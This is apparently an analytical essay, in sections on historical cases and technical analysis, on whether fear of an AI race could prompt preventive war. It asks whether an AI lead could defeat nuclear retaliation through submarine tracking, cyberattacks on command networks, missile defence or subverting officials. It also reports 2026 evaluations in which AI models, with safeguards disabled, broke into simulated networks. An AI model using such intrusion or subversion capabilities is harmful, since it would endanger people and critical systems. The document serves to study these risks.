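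Another problem with surveys is that people answer alone and quickly. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with a survey using the same scenario, 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of survey respondents. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, argue that experimental surveys capture emotional attitudes while ordinary polls capture more considered opinions. If so, neither kind of survey shows what someone would decide after days of argument with advisers.

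Low stakes probably distort the findings about fear more than those about confidence. A volunteer can easily become overconfident about an imaginary cyber weapon, but would struggle to feel the terror of a leader who may soon lose the means to protect a real country. That terror might make a leader more careful, just as vulnerability made many players more careful, or it might provoke an early attack, which none of the vulnerable teams without a cyber weapon chose.

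## Historical cases: preventive war considered when retaliation was weak or absent

Unlike volunteers in a crisis game, governments risk real losses when they decide whether to attack. Against rivals with few or no nuclear weapons, they have sometimes attacked and sometimes held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb, or China before China's first nuclear test. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States have both attacked Iran. None of these rivals could have retaliated with a large nuclear attack, so fear of one can't explain why some were attacked and others weren't.

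### Who urged war on the Soviet Union

Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and August 1949, and for several years after that the Soviet Union could have delivered very few to American cities. Many of those who wanted a preventive attack during this period were Air Force officers. According to *Winged Defiance*, a history of their campaign, a circle of top generals drafted plans for preventive war, pressed the idea on civilian leaders and taught it at the Air War College, although it contradicted the stated policies of Presidents Truman and Eisenhower.

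General Orvil Anderson ran the Air War College from 1947. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces his views to a report on the bombing of Japan. The report, whose main author was Anderson, argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be self-defence. After Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

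Shortly before, on 25 August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had told an audience in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". He compared this to the American Revolution. *What Are We Waiting For* quotes him as saying that its patriots had become "aggressors for freedom". The government disowned the speech.

Vandenberg had already heard much the same argument in private. In April 1950 General George Kenney (1950), who commanded the Air University, wrote to him that the Soviet Union might have 300 atomic bombs by mid-1952 (later estimates put the real number at around 50). Kenney admitted that his figure might be much too high, but said that the country had to plan for what was possible. He expected the Soviet army to overrun Europe if the United States waited to be attacked, and doubted that American fighters would intercept any of the first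 wave of bombers in a surprise attack. He thought the only way to be certain of winning was to take the offensive as soon as possible. Kenney denied that this would be a preventive war, because he considered the two countries to be at war already.

Other proposals from these years are closer to preemption. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the United States to be ready to take offensive measures before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him, but acknowledged that the decision was political. Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained in a covering letter that the passages concerned a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile calls all of this preventive war, although nobody specified how close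 the enemy's attack had to be.

### What official policy said

In the same month as Kenney's letter, Truman's advisers completed *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of strategy. *NSC 68* described as powerful the argument for war that the free world might be unable to mobilise its resources without one. It also warned that the Soviet Union would probably be capable of a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years.

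NSC-68 rejected preventive war. It estimated that American bombs could deal a powerful blow but would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. The resulting war would be long and would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe that the United States wanted to protect. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards.

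NSC 68 made an exception for preemption. If a Soviet attack was demonstrably on its way, the document called for American forces to strike before it landed, if possible.

The drafters proposed a rapid build-up of American and allied strength instead of war, to postpone the dangerous date. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a decisive-advantage belief. The drafters thought that the Kremlin wanted to dominate the world and that the balance of power was moving in its favour, but that the free world had far more economic potential and could reverse the trend. A government that feared losing an AI race might make the same choice if it believed it could still catch up, but it would have less reason to if it thought the race was nearly over.

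The policy was less defensive than it sounds. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, which draws on his earlier article "A 'Wasting Asset'", points out that the aim was to build such overwhelming power that the Soviet Union would retreat without a shot being fired. Paul Nitze, who drafted most of the document, was willing to accept a higher risk of general war to achieve this. But the military balance took two years to change, and by then the Truman administration was about to leave office. Eisenhower reduced military spending, and by the end of 1954 the United States had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

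Eisenhower had considered preventive war himself. In a memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in September 1953, he worried that an endless arms race would drive the country into war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best possible moment. Powell describes the same motive for war, the cost of deterring a rival forever. Around the end of 1954, Eisenhower's administration explicitly rejected preventive war in its statement of basic security policy.

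### Why no attack came

The simplest explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes planners who assumed they had a large stockpile when the country had nine weapons. According to the historian David Holloway, a study for the Joint Chiefs concluded in May 1949 that even atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Gentile adds that the study predicted the strikes would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but might also unite the population and make it more willing to fight.

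A shortage of bombs can't explain why the United States held back throughout the period, because it had about 300 by 1950 and well over a thousand by the end of 1954. But by then the Soviet Union had a growing arsenal too, so the United States never had both a large stockpile and complete safety from nuclear retaliation.

The Soviet army's threat to Europe better explains American restraint. Stalin could not bomb Chicago in 1948, but his army could have occupied Paris, and American officials wanted to prevent that. The nuclear monopoly therefore did not free the United States from retaliation. Kenney accepted these facts but still favored striking first. If war was coming anyway, Europe would be lost whether or not the United States struck first, and doing so would at least improve American chances. But if war might never come, an attack would sacrifice Europe for nothing. The disagreement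 was therefore mostly about whether war was inevitable, which officials could not determine by counting bombs or divisions.

Moral objections are more prominent in *NSC 68* than in the crisis games that Pauly studied, but they are hard to separate from practical ones because the drafters also worried about what the public and the allies would think. Truman sounded more definite in his memoirs, where he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into a time when military planners were mainly concerned with winning.

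The drafters also doubted that victory would last, which was a reason not to attack however many bombs the United States had. Somebody would have had to govern or contain a ruined Soviet Union while Western Europe was also in ruins. All four considerations weighed against attacking, so the case can't show which was decisive. The expected loss of Europe and the poor prospects of a quick victory probably mattered most, since Kenney conceded the first and the military's own study supported the second.

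### China in 1963–64 and 1969

A war with China over its bomb programme would not have put Western Europe at risk in the same way, and the programme had a limited number of sites. President Kennedy seriously considered stopping it. In July 1963 Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, and Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

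The following April, Robert Johnson of the State Department's policy planning staff examined the case for an attack and advised against it. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the military balance, because the United States could still destroy China in return. Bombing the sites would delay the programme by a few years at best, and American intelligence might not have located them all.

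That last doubt was reasonable, because China's first bomb, tested on 16 October 1964, used enriched uranium, while American analysts had expected plutonium. An attack based on their understanding of the programme might have hit the wrong plants.

A month before the test, President Johnson's senior advisers had decided against an unprovoked attack, but they said the United States should seriously consider striking the nuclear sites if it was already fighting China for another reason. The political scientist Jack Levy mentions a similar attitude among German leaders in 1914, who wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. A government that rejects a preventive attack in peacetime can still have a preventive motive to strike during a crisis.

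American officials did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from China, though they had to consider a wider war in Asia and the chance that Moscow would back its estranged ally. They also expected deterrence to keep working after China had the bomb. A government that expected a rival's AI to end deterrence would not have that reassurance.

By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had few weapons and few means of delivering them to Soviet cities. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a disputed river island in March, Soviet officials began to hint at an attack on China's nuclear sites. In August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks opened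 the next month.

It is still unclear whether Moscow was planning to attack or trying to frighten China into negotiating. If it was a bluff, it may have worked. China's few bombs may have made Soviet leaders more careful, but a land war against the world's most populous country would have been unattractive even without them, and President Nixon did not want to see China crushed. So the case can't show that a very small arsenal is enough to deter a preventive attack.

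### Iraq and Syria

Levy argues that even a limited shift in power can provoke a preventive strike, especially if it would take a state across an important military threshold. He says the clearest case is getting nuclear weapons, and cites Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria as examples.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so it could do little in response. But after the attack it went on to build a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered how far the programme had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

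In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in the Syrian desert. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor, and President George W. Bush had declined. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme. Neither country had to fear nuclear retaliation, but Israel attacked because it was much closer to Syria and saw the reactor as a far greater danger.

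### Iran since 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran has not since let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, return to the bombed sites.

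Nobody outside Iran can say what happened to its highly enriched uranium. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the stockpile at 441 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran has also kept inspectors out of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared to the IAEA in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left other governments knowing much less about the programme. Their next decision is harder because they have to guess how dangerous the programme is.

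The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a much larger war. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The conflict was still unresolved in early December.

This second war is a less clear case of preventive attack than the first, because American officials gave several reasons for it. They wanted to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but also to destroy its missiles and navy and to change its government. Some called the war preemptive, but Senator Mark Warner, whom the administration had briefed beforehand, said there was no evidence that Iran had been about to attack the United States.

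Iran could not threaten American cities with nuclear weapons, and its ability to do great economic harm did not prevent the war. The attackers may have expected less harm than they suffered, or thought the aim was worth it. Either way, the threat of conventional and economic retaliation restrained them less than the threat to Western Europe had restrained Truman.

### How often weaker states defied a nuclear power

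*Tempting Fate*, by the political scientist Paul Avey, shows that many states without nuclear weapons have gone to war with states that had them. One widely used list contains sixteen such wars from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between states without nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear state often started the confrontation. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973.

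The two groups contain very different numbers of pairs of states, so their totals can't be compared as if they were rates. In a world of 190 states, eight of them with nuclear weapons, there are 1,456 pairs in which only one side has the weapons and 16,471 in which neither does. If the number of wars in each group is about equal, a pair with one nuclear state is roughly eleven times as likely to go to war. That doesn't mean nuclear weapons cause wars, because nuclear states tend to be powerful countries with interests far from home, and most pairs of non-nuclear states have nothing to fight about.

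Avey explains the weaker states' behaviour as a calculated gamble. Using nuclear weapons can destroy what a state is fighting for, harm its friends, bring in new enemies and encourage other countries to build the bomb. A weaker state can fight if it keeps the danger to its opponent too low to justify these consequences. This leads to the odd prediction that states with strong conventional forces must be more careful than weak ones, because they come closer to giving a nuclear opponent good reason to use its weapons.

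The fighting in the sixteen wars mostly fits this account. Ten of the wars were fought entirely outside the nuclear state's territory, and the weaker side did not threaten the nuclear state's survival in any of the sixteen. As in Pauly's crisis games, the nuclear state never used nuclear weapons, even though most of its opponents could not have retaliated in kind.

This record also suggests that a decisive AI lead may be less decisive than it seems. Nuclear powers have often failed to get their way against opponents without nuclear weapons, because those opponents correctly judged that the nuclear powers would not use theirs. An AI lead would be different if it gave a state easy and precise ways to coerce others, since a threat to disable a few computers is more believable than a threat to destroy a city.

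### What separated attack from restraint

| Decision | Possible nuclear reply | Other retaliation to fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | None until August 1949 | Loss of Western Europe | No attack |
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1950–54 | Small but growing | Loss of Western Europe | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | None from China | Wider war in Asia | No attack |
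| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Very small | Long land war | Threats, then talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | None | Little, as Iraq was fighting Iran | Attack |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles or a border war | Attack |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | None | Little | No attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026 | None | Missiles, and disruption of oil supplies in 2026 | Attack |

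All the attacks were on states with no nuclear weapons, which fits the idea that fear of nuclear retaliation restrains attackers. But the United States also held back three times when its target had no nuclear weapons.

The size of the task explains part of the difference. Israel could destroy a reactor in a single raid, while the United States would have had to defeat the whole Soviet Union. But China's programme in 1964 and Syria's reactor were also limited targets, and Washington chose not to bomb either. In both cases, American officials doubted that the danger was great enough to justify an attack. Israel was small and close to its targets, and its leaders regarded a hostile neighbour's bomb as a threat to the country's survival.

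Beliefs about the future therefore seem to matter at least as much as the chance of retaliation, and they can be badly wrong, as Kenney's estimate of the Soviet arsenal was. Expectations about delay matter too. Robert Johnson thought a delay of a few years did not justify a war with China, while Israel has repeatedly acted as if such a delay was worthwhile.

None of these cases closely resembles an attack by the state that is behind in an AI race. The governments that attacked were stronger than their targets and had nuclear weapons when their targets did not. The lagging state would be attacking a stronger rival that could destroy its cities. The Soviet threat to China in 1969 is the only case in which a state openly raised the prospect of striking a nuclear-armed rival's programme, and the Soviet Union was the stronger side.

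The cases can't be used to estimate a rate of attack either, since they are well known because governments attacked or seriously considered it. Three of the five countries in the table suffered attacks. But Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built their first nuclear weapons without anyone bombing their programmes. Adding them lowers the share from three in five to three in twelve. Some of the seven were allies of the states best able to attack them, so they may not belong in the comparison, but North Korea certainly does. The Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor in 1994 and chose to negotiate, with thousands of North Korean guns in range of Seoul.

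## Technical analysis: whether an AI lead could end nuclear retaliation

Governments have bombed the nuclear programmes of states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. A lead in AI might leave a nuclear-armed state almost as exposed, but only if the leading state could destroy nearly all of its weapons, block the orders to fire them, shoot down the missiles or win over the people in charge. None of these looks achievable with high confidence against a major nuclear power that has time to respond. A lead is much more likely to weaken retaliation than to end it. The strongest argument that it could end retaliation depends on AI advancing faster than the defender can respond.

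### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missiles in silos can't move, so an attacker already knows where they are. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by hiding. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find all of these submarines and launchers at about the same time and track them until its own weapons arrived.

Submarines are the harder target because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most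 can't travel for long or communicate far in secret. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, since it might carry as many as 200 warheads.

Submarines can't always stay hidden. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but according to Winter-Levy, the United States still never came close to being able to disarm it. A state that feared an AI-monitored ocean would also have options the Soviet Union never needed. For example, Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy could reach them.

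Mobile launchers are easier to see, but they move often. A launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last photographed it. After three minutes, the circle is only 28 square kilometres, which a few warheads could cover. AI that analyses images within minutes could therefore make launchers much easier to target. Recognising vehicles in satellite pictures is the kind of task AI does well, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs to train on.

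A simple countermeasure is to move launchers faster, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker must search or bomb. The attacker's land-based missile can take half an hour to arrive, so even a perfect sighting of the launcher when that missile is fired would not be enough unless the attacker could redirect the warhead in flight. The defender could also hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or, in a crisis, shoot down the satellites, and most of these measures need no advanced AI.

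### Disabling nuclear command

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, airborne command posts and radio links. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate even after the network has failed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the country's leaders were dead.

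A cyber attack would have to defeat both the main network and these backups. Winter-Levy considers such an attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. He thinks it might give the attacker time to strike submarines and launchers, rather than prevent retaliation by itself. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the rival's systems for a long time beforehand. If the rival noticed, it might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

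The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network. It would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world. Players in the cyber experiment by Schneider and colleagues were simply told that their weapon was highly likely to work.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon proposes countering the cyber threat by disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks much more rigorously, a practice known as air-gapping. Where radio links are unavoidable, he would combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that even a very advanced AI could not reliably cross an air gap.

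A disarming cyberattack would have to reliably cross many air gaps, which separate computers from the internet, and then work everywhere within minutes. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did reach machines that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. But somebody had to carry it in, and it did its damage over months.

### The cyber and cryptography results of late 2026

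AI's hacking ability has improved very quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a much more secure simulated network, in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body, had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

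The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A nuclear command network would have expert defenders, and its most important parts would not be connected to anything a remote hacker could reach. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but that record is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, which would be too low for a government risking its own cities.

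The results matter more for the ordinary networks around a nuclear force, such as those of contractors, repair yards and personnel offices. Isolated systems still need parts, updates and people from outside. An intruder in the ordinary networks might learn when submarines go to sea, tamper with software before engineers install it, or find an officer to blackmail.

Defenders will use AI too, but they may be slower to benefit than attackers, according to Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose view is reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By September, however, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and attacks had not risen comparably.

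AI has also produced new results in cryptography. On 30 November Anthropic published work by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The main result was a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the attack does not break current American standards, but it expects the attack to improve. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that American officials were urging a faster switch to newer methods because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. Outsiders can't tell whether those discoveries affect any military system.

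A state that broke its rival's encryption might read secret messages or forge orders, but this alone would not let it find a silent submarine or stop a captain from firing. No mathematical breakthrough could break Fearon's printed codes if they were truly random, never reused, and at least as long as the messages they protected, though someone could still steal them.

### Stopping the surviving missiles

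If a first strike had destroyed most of a rival's missiles, missile defence would only have to stop the rest. Govind Pimpale, who makes the technical case for a disarming strike in AI Frontiers, gives defence this role. It would still have to detect each launch, track warheads moving at twenty times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them, all in less than thirty minutes.

AI could help with tracking and perhaps with designing lighter interceptors. Recognising decoys is harder, because the software would need data on what the rival's decoys look like. The rival could hide them, or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data. Cost is another obstacle. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

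Pimpale proposes stationing tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an American idea from the 1980s that proved too expensive to pursue. Fearon replies that an opponent would have many ways to evade any missile defence. It could use manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, or put warheads into partial orbit so that they arrive from unexpected directions. If the opponent chose their routes at random, an AI could not predict them, however intelligent, because the information would not exist until the choice was made.

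Some weapons would avoid a missile shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. A desperate state might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. This might preserve its ability to retaliate, but a government that found a foreign nuclear bomb in one of its ports could easily conclude that an attack had begun.

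The builder of a missile shield could test it against its own missiles, but the first test against the rival's whole arsenal, including decoys the builder had never seen, would be a real attack.

### Subverting the people in charge

An attacker might not need to defeat the weapons if it could persuade, blackmail or kill the people who control them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order American nuclear use. Killing the president with a drone could delay retaliation until a successor took over. The United States could guard against this by letting more people give the order. A state could also build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch.

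Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders at will, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well crafted, could turn officials or soldiers against their own core interests.

However, subversion doesn't require persuading everyone. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the keys to US Navy codes for about seventeen years before his arrest in 1985. He did it for money. An AI that could find and approach thousands of people like Walker would be dangerous even if most of them refused.

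A spy who reveals secrets is much more useful for finding weapons than for preventing their use. To stop retaliation, an attacker would need the cooperation of somebody in every chain of command that could fire, including submarine crews who spend months at sea with little outside contact. Each attempt to recruit someone would risk exposing the whole plan, because that person could report it. The attacker also would not know until a nuclear war began whether its recruits would obey.

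### How confidence falls with the number of steps

A disarming strike has to destroy many targets at once. If each target has the same independent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all is that chance raised to the power of the number of targets.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |
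| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Missile defence can greatly improve these odds. A hypothetical rival might have 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and six submarines at sea with 48 warheads each. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine would have a 27 percent chance of destroying them all. If it could also intercept nine in ten of the surviving warheads, its chance of escaping any nuclear explosion on its territory would rise to about 67 percent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the submarines, because a single surviving submarine would probably get about five warheads through.

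These calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which is unrealistic. An AI tracking system may work against every launcher, or a new kind of decoy may make it fail against all of them. If the only thing that could go wrong were a single hidden flaw, and the chance of it were 1 percent, the attacker would have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, rather than 37 percent. Multiplying probabilities can therefore make a first strike look harder than it is.

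This doesn't help an attacker much unless it knows how likely the hidden flaw is. To be 95 percent sure of a failure rate below 1 percent, an attacker would need about 300 realistic trials without a failure, and for a rate below 0.1 percent, about 3,000. It could practise parts of the plan, for instance by tracking a submarine in peacetime and checking whether the submarine returned to port when predicted, but it could not practise the whole attack against a rival that was trying to survive.

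This problem is Fearon's main reason for arguing that mutual vulnerability will outlast AGI. He can't see how an AI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps must go right and no realistic test is possible, though he doesn't claim that such a strike is physically impossible. A simulation would be full of assumptions about the rival, and a more sophisticated one might only make a wrong estimate more convincing. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this claim enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

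### Geist's argument from computational limits

Edward Geist, a RAND scholar, goes further than Fearon. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that even a superintelligent AI could not combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Fearon reports that Geist thinks quantum computers might not help either.

Suppose two sensors each detect ten objects, and the attacker wants to know which detections come from the same object. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair them. A third such sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. Computer scientists know an efficient way to find the best match between two sets, but for the general problem with three or more, nobody has found a method that stays fast as the numbers grow.

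That doesn't settle the question, because an attacker needs only a good enough answer, and programs often find excellent approximate answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. Winter-Levy says he is not sure he would go as far as Geist. A stronger part of the argument is that no amount of computing can recover information the sensors never collected. If a decoy looks the same as a real launcher to every sensor, a more intelligent machine still can't tell them apart.

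Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, published by Perry World House, describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. An AI could schedule launcher movements, invent false radio traffic and work out which decoys would best confuse the enemy. A laggard's AI would have to fool a better one, but it might succeed because it only has to create doubt, while the attacker has to remove nearly all of it. If its weapons are cheap enough, the attacker could instead bomb every possible target, real or fake.

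### The case for a decisive lead

Pimpale argues that the steps of a disarming strike have always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s. The AI leader would build large fleets of radar satellites to find launchers and the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use light pulses to look for submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones would track them. Precise, low-yield warheads would destroy the silos. Missiles fired from nearby submarines on low, fast paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving little time to launch on warning.

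Greater precision could also weaken the moral restraint on nuclear use. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike with small weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. If he is right, a leader who would never order a Cold War-style attack might consider such a strike.

The outcome depends on what each side pays to counter the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the owner of the missiles wins the competition. Pimpale reverses this by supposing that AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, and cheap decoys could give the missile's owner the advantage again.

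Even the tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending AI might replace. Research takes 28 to 48 percent and administration 21 to 22 percent. If AI made both free, the companies would still have to pay for production, and their total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by about two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale argues reasonably that they could fall a long way. A device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, because so much of the price covers design and testing. Still, his forecast needs savings throughout the supply chain, as well as in the rocket companies' own research and administration.

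The defender would have to stay behind while the leader built satellites, interceptors and underwater sensors, which are hard to hide and would take years. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario, which Goldstein and Salib discuss, superintelligent AI finds nuclear weapons with new sensors and disables them with billions of tiny drones. The leader would have to manufacture those drones too. Fearon emphasises that a brilliant design becomes a military capability only after thousands of decisions about production, training and organisation, and that people in different offices will disagree about many of them.

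Very fast AI progress is the most serious challenge to this reassurance. Winter-Levy thinks the key question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If AI improved from human level to far beyond it within months, a rival might not have time to buy decoys or change its patrols. Better software for analysing intelligence could be especially dangerous, because it might help the leader find weapons using data it already had, and the rival would have nothing to notice. He still expects governments to be slow to trust and use such a system. That seems likely in peacetime, but a government that feared an imminent attack might be less patient.

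Fearon objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, no defence would work against any imagined threat, and it would make little sense to race for powers that nobody could trust even their own government with. This is a fair criticism of such arguments, but it isn't evidence about what AI will be able to do. A lead of a year or two, at anything like the present pace of progress, looks very unlikely to make a disarming strike possible. Nobody has a good basis for a confident estimate if the lead is much longer or progress is extremely rapid.

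### Dominance over a state that keeps its arsenal

Fearon argues that a country cannot use wealth to conquer a nuclear state, citing North Korea as evidence. He is answering the idea that an AI leader might become rich enough to dominate its rivals without disarming them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still can't make it give up its weapons. The American economy is also about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Moscow on the issues Russia cares about most.

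These examples are good evidence that wealth doesn't make invasion safe, but weaker evidence that it never could, because a rich enough state could buy the means to disarm its rival. Spending $3.5 trillion on missile defence over twenty years would take about 0.6 percent of today's American economy each year, or 0.06 percent of an economy ten times larger. Explosive growth would make Pimpale's satellites and interceptors much more affordable, provided the rival's economy did not grow nearly as fast. Fearon's reply therefore depends on his earlier claim that a poorer state can always protect its weapons cheaply.

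A leader could also gain a great deal without threatening its rival's survival. Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear weapons to keep protecting a laggard's own territory but not its influence abroad. An AI superpower could win one proxy war after another, because no single defeat would be worth a nuclear exchange to the laggard. On their view, a United States that lost the AI race might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion. The United States would suffer a severe loss of power, but China would still be far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

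Political subversion is harder to deter, because there may be no clear attack to retaliate against. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division, which could leave a state unable to act collectively. A nuclear arsenal offers little protection against such division; the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke apart in 1991.

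The Soviet collapse also shows the limits of this route. It owed much to economic failure and nationalism at home, and no foreign government controlled what followed. Russia inherited most of the arsenal and later became hostile to the West again. To turn a rival's breakdown into lasting dominance, an AI leader would have to shape the next government or keep any future government weak.

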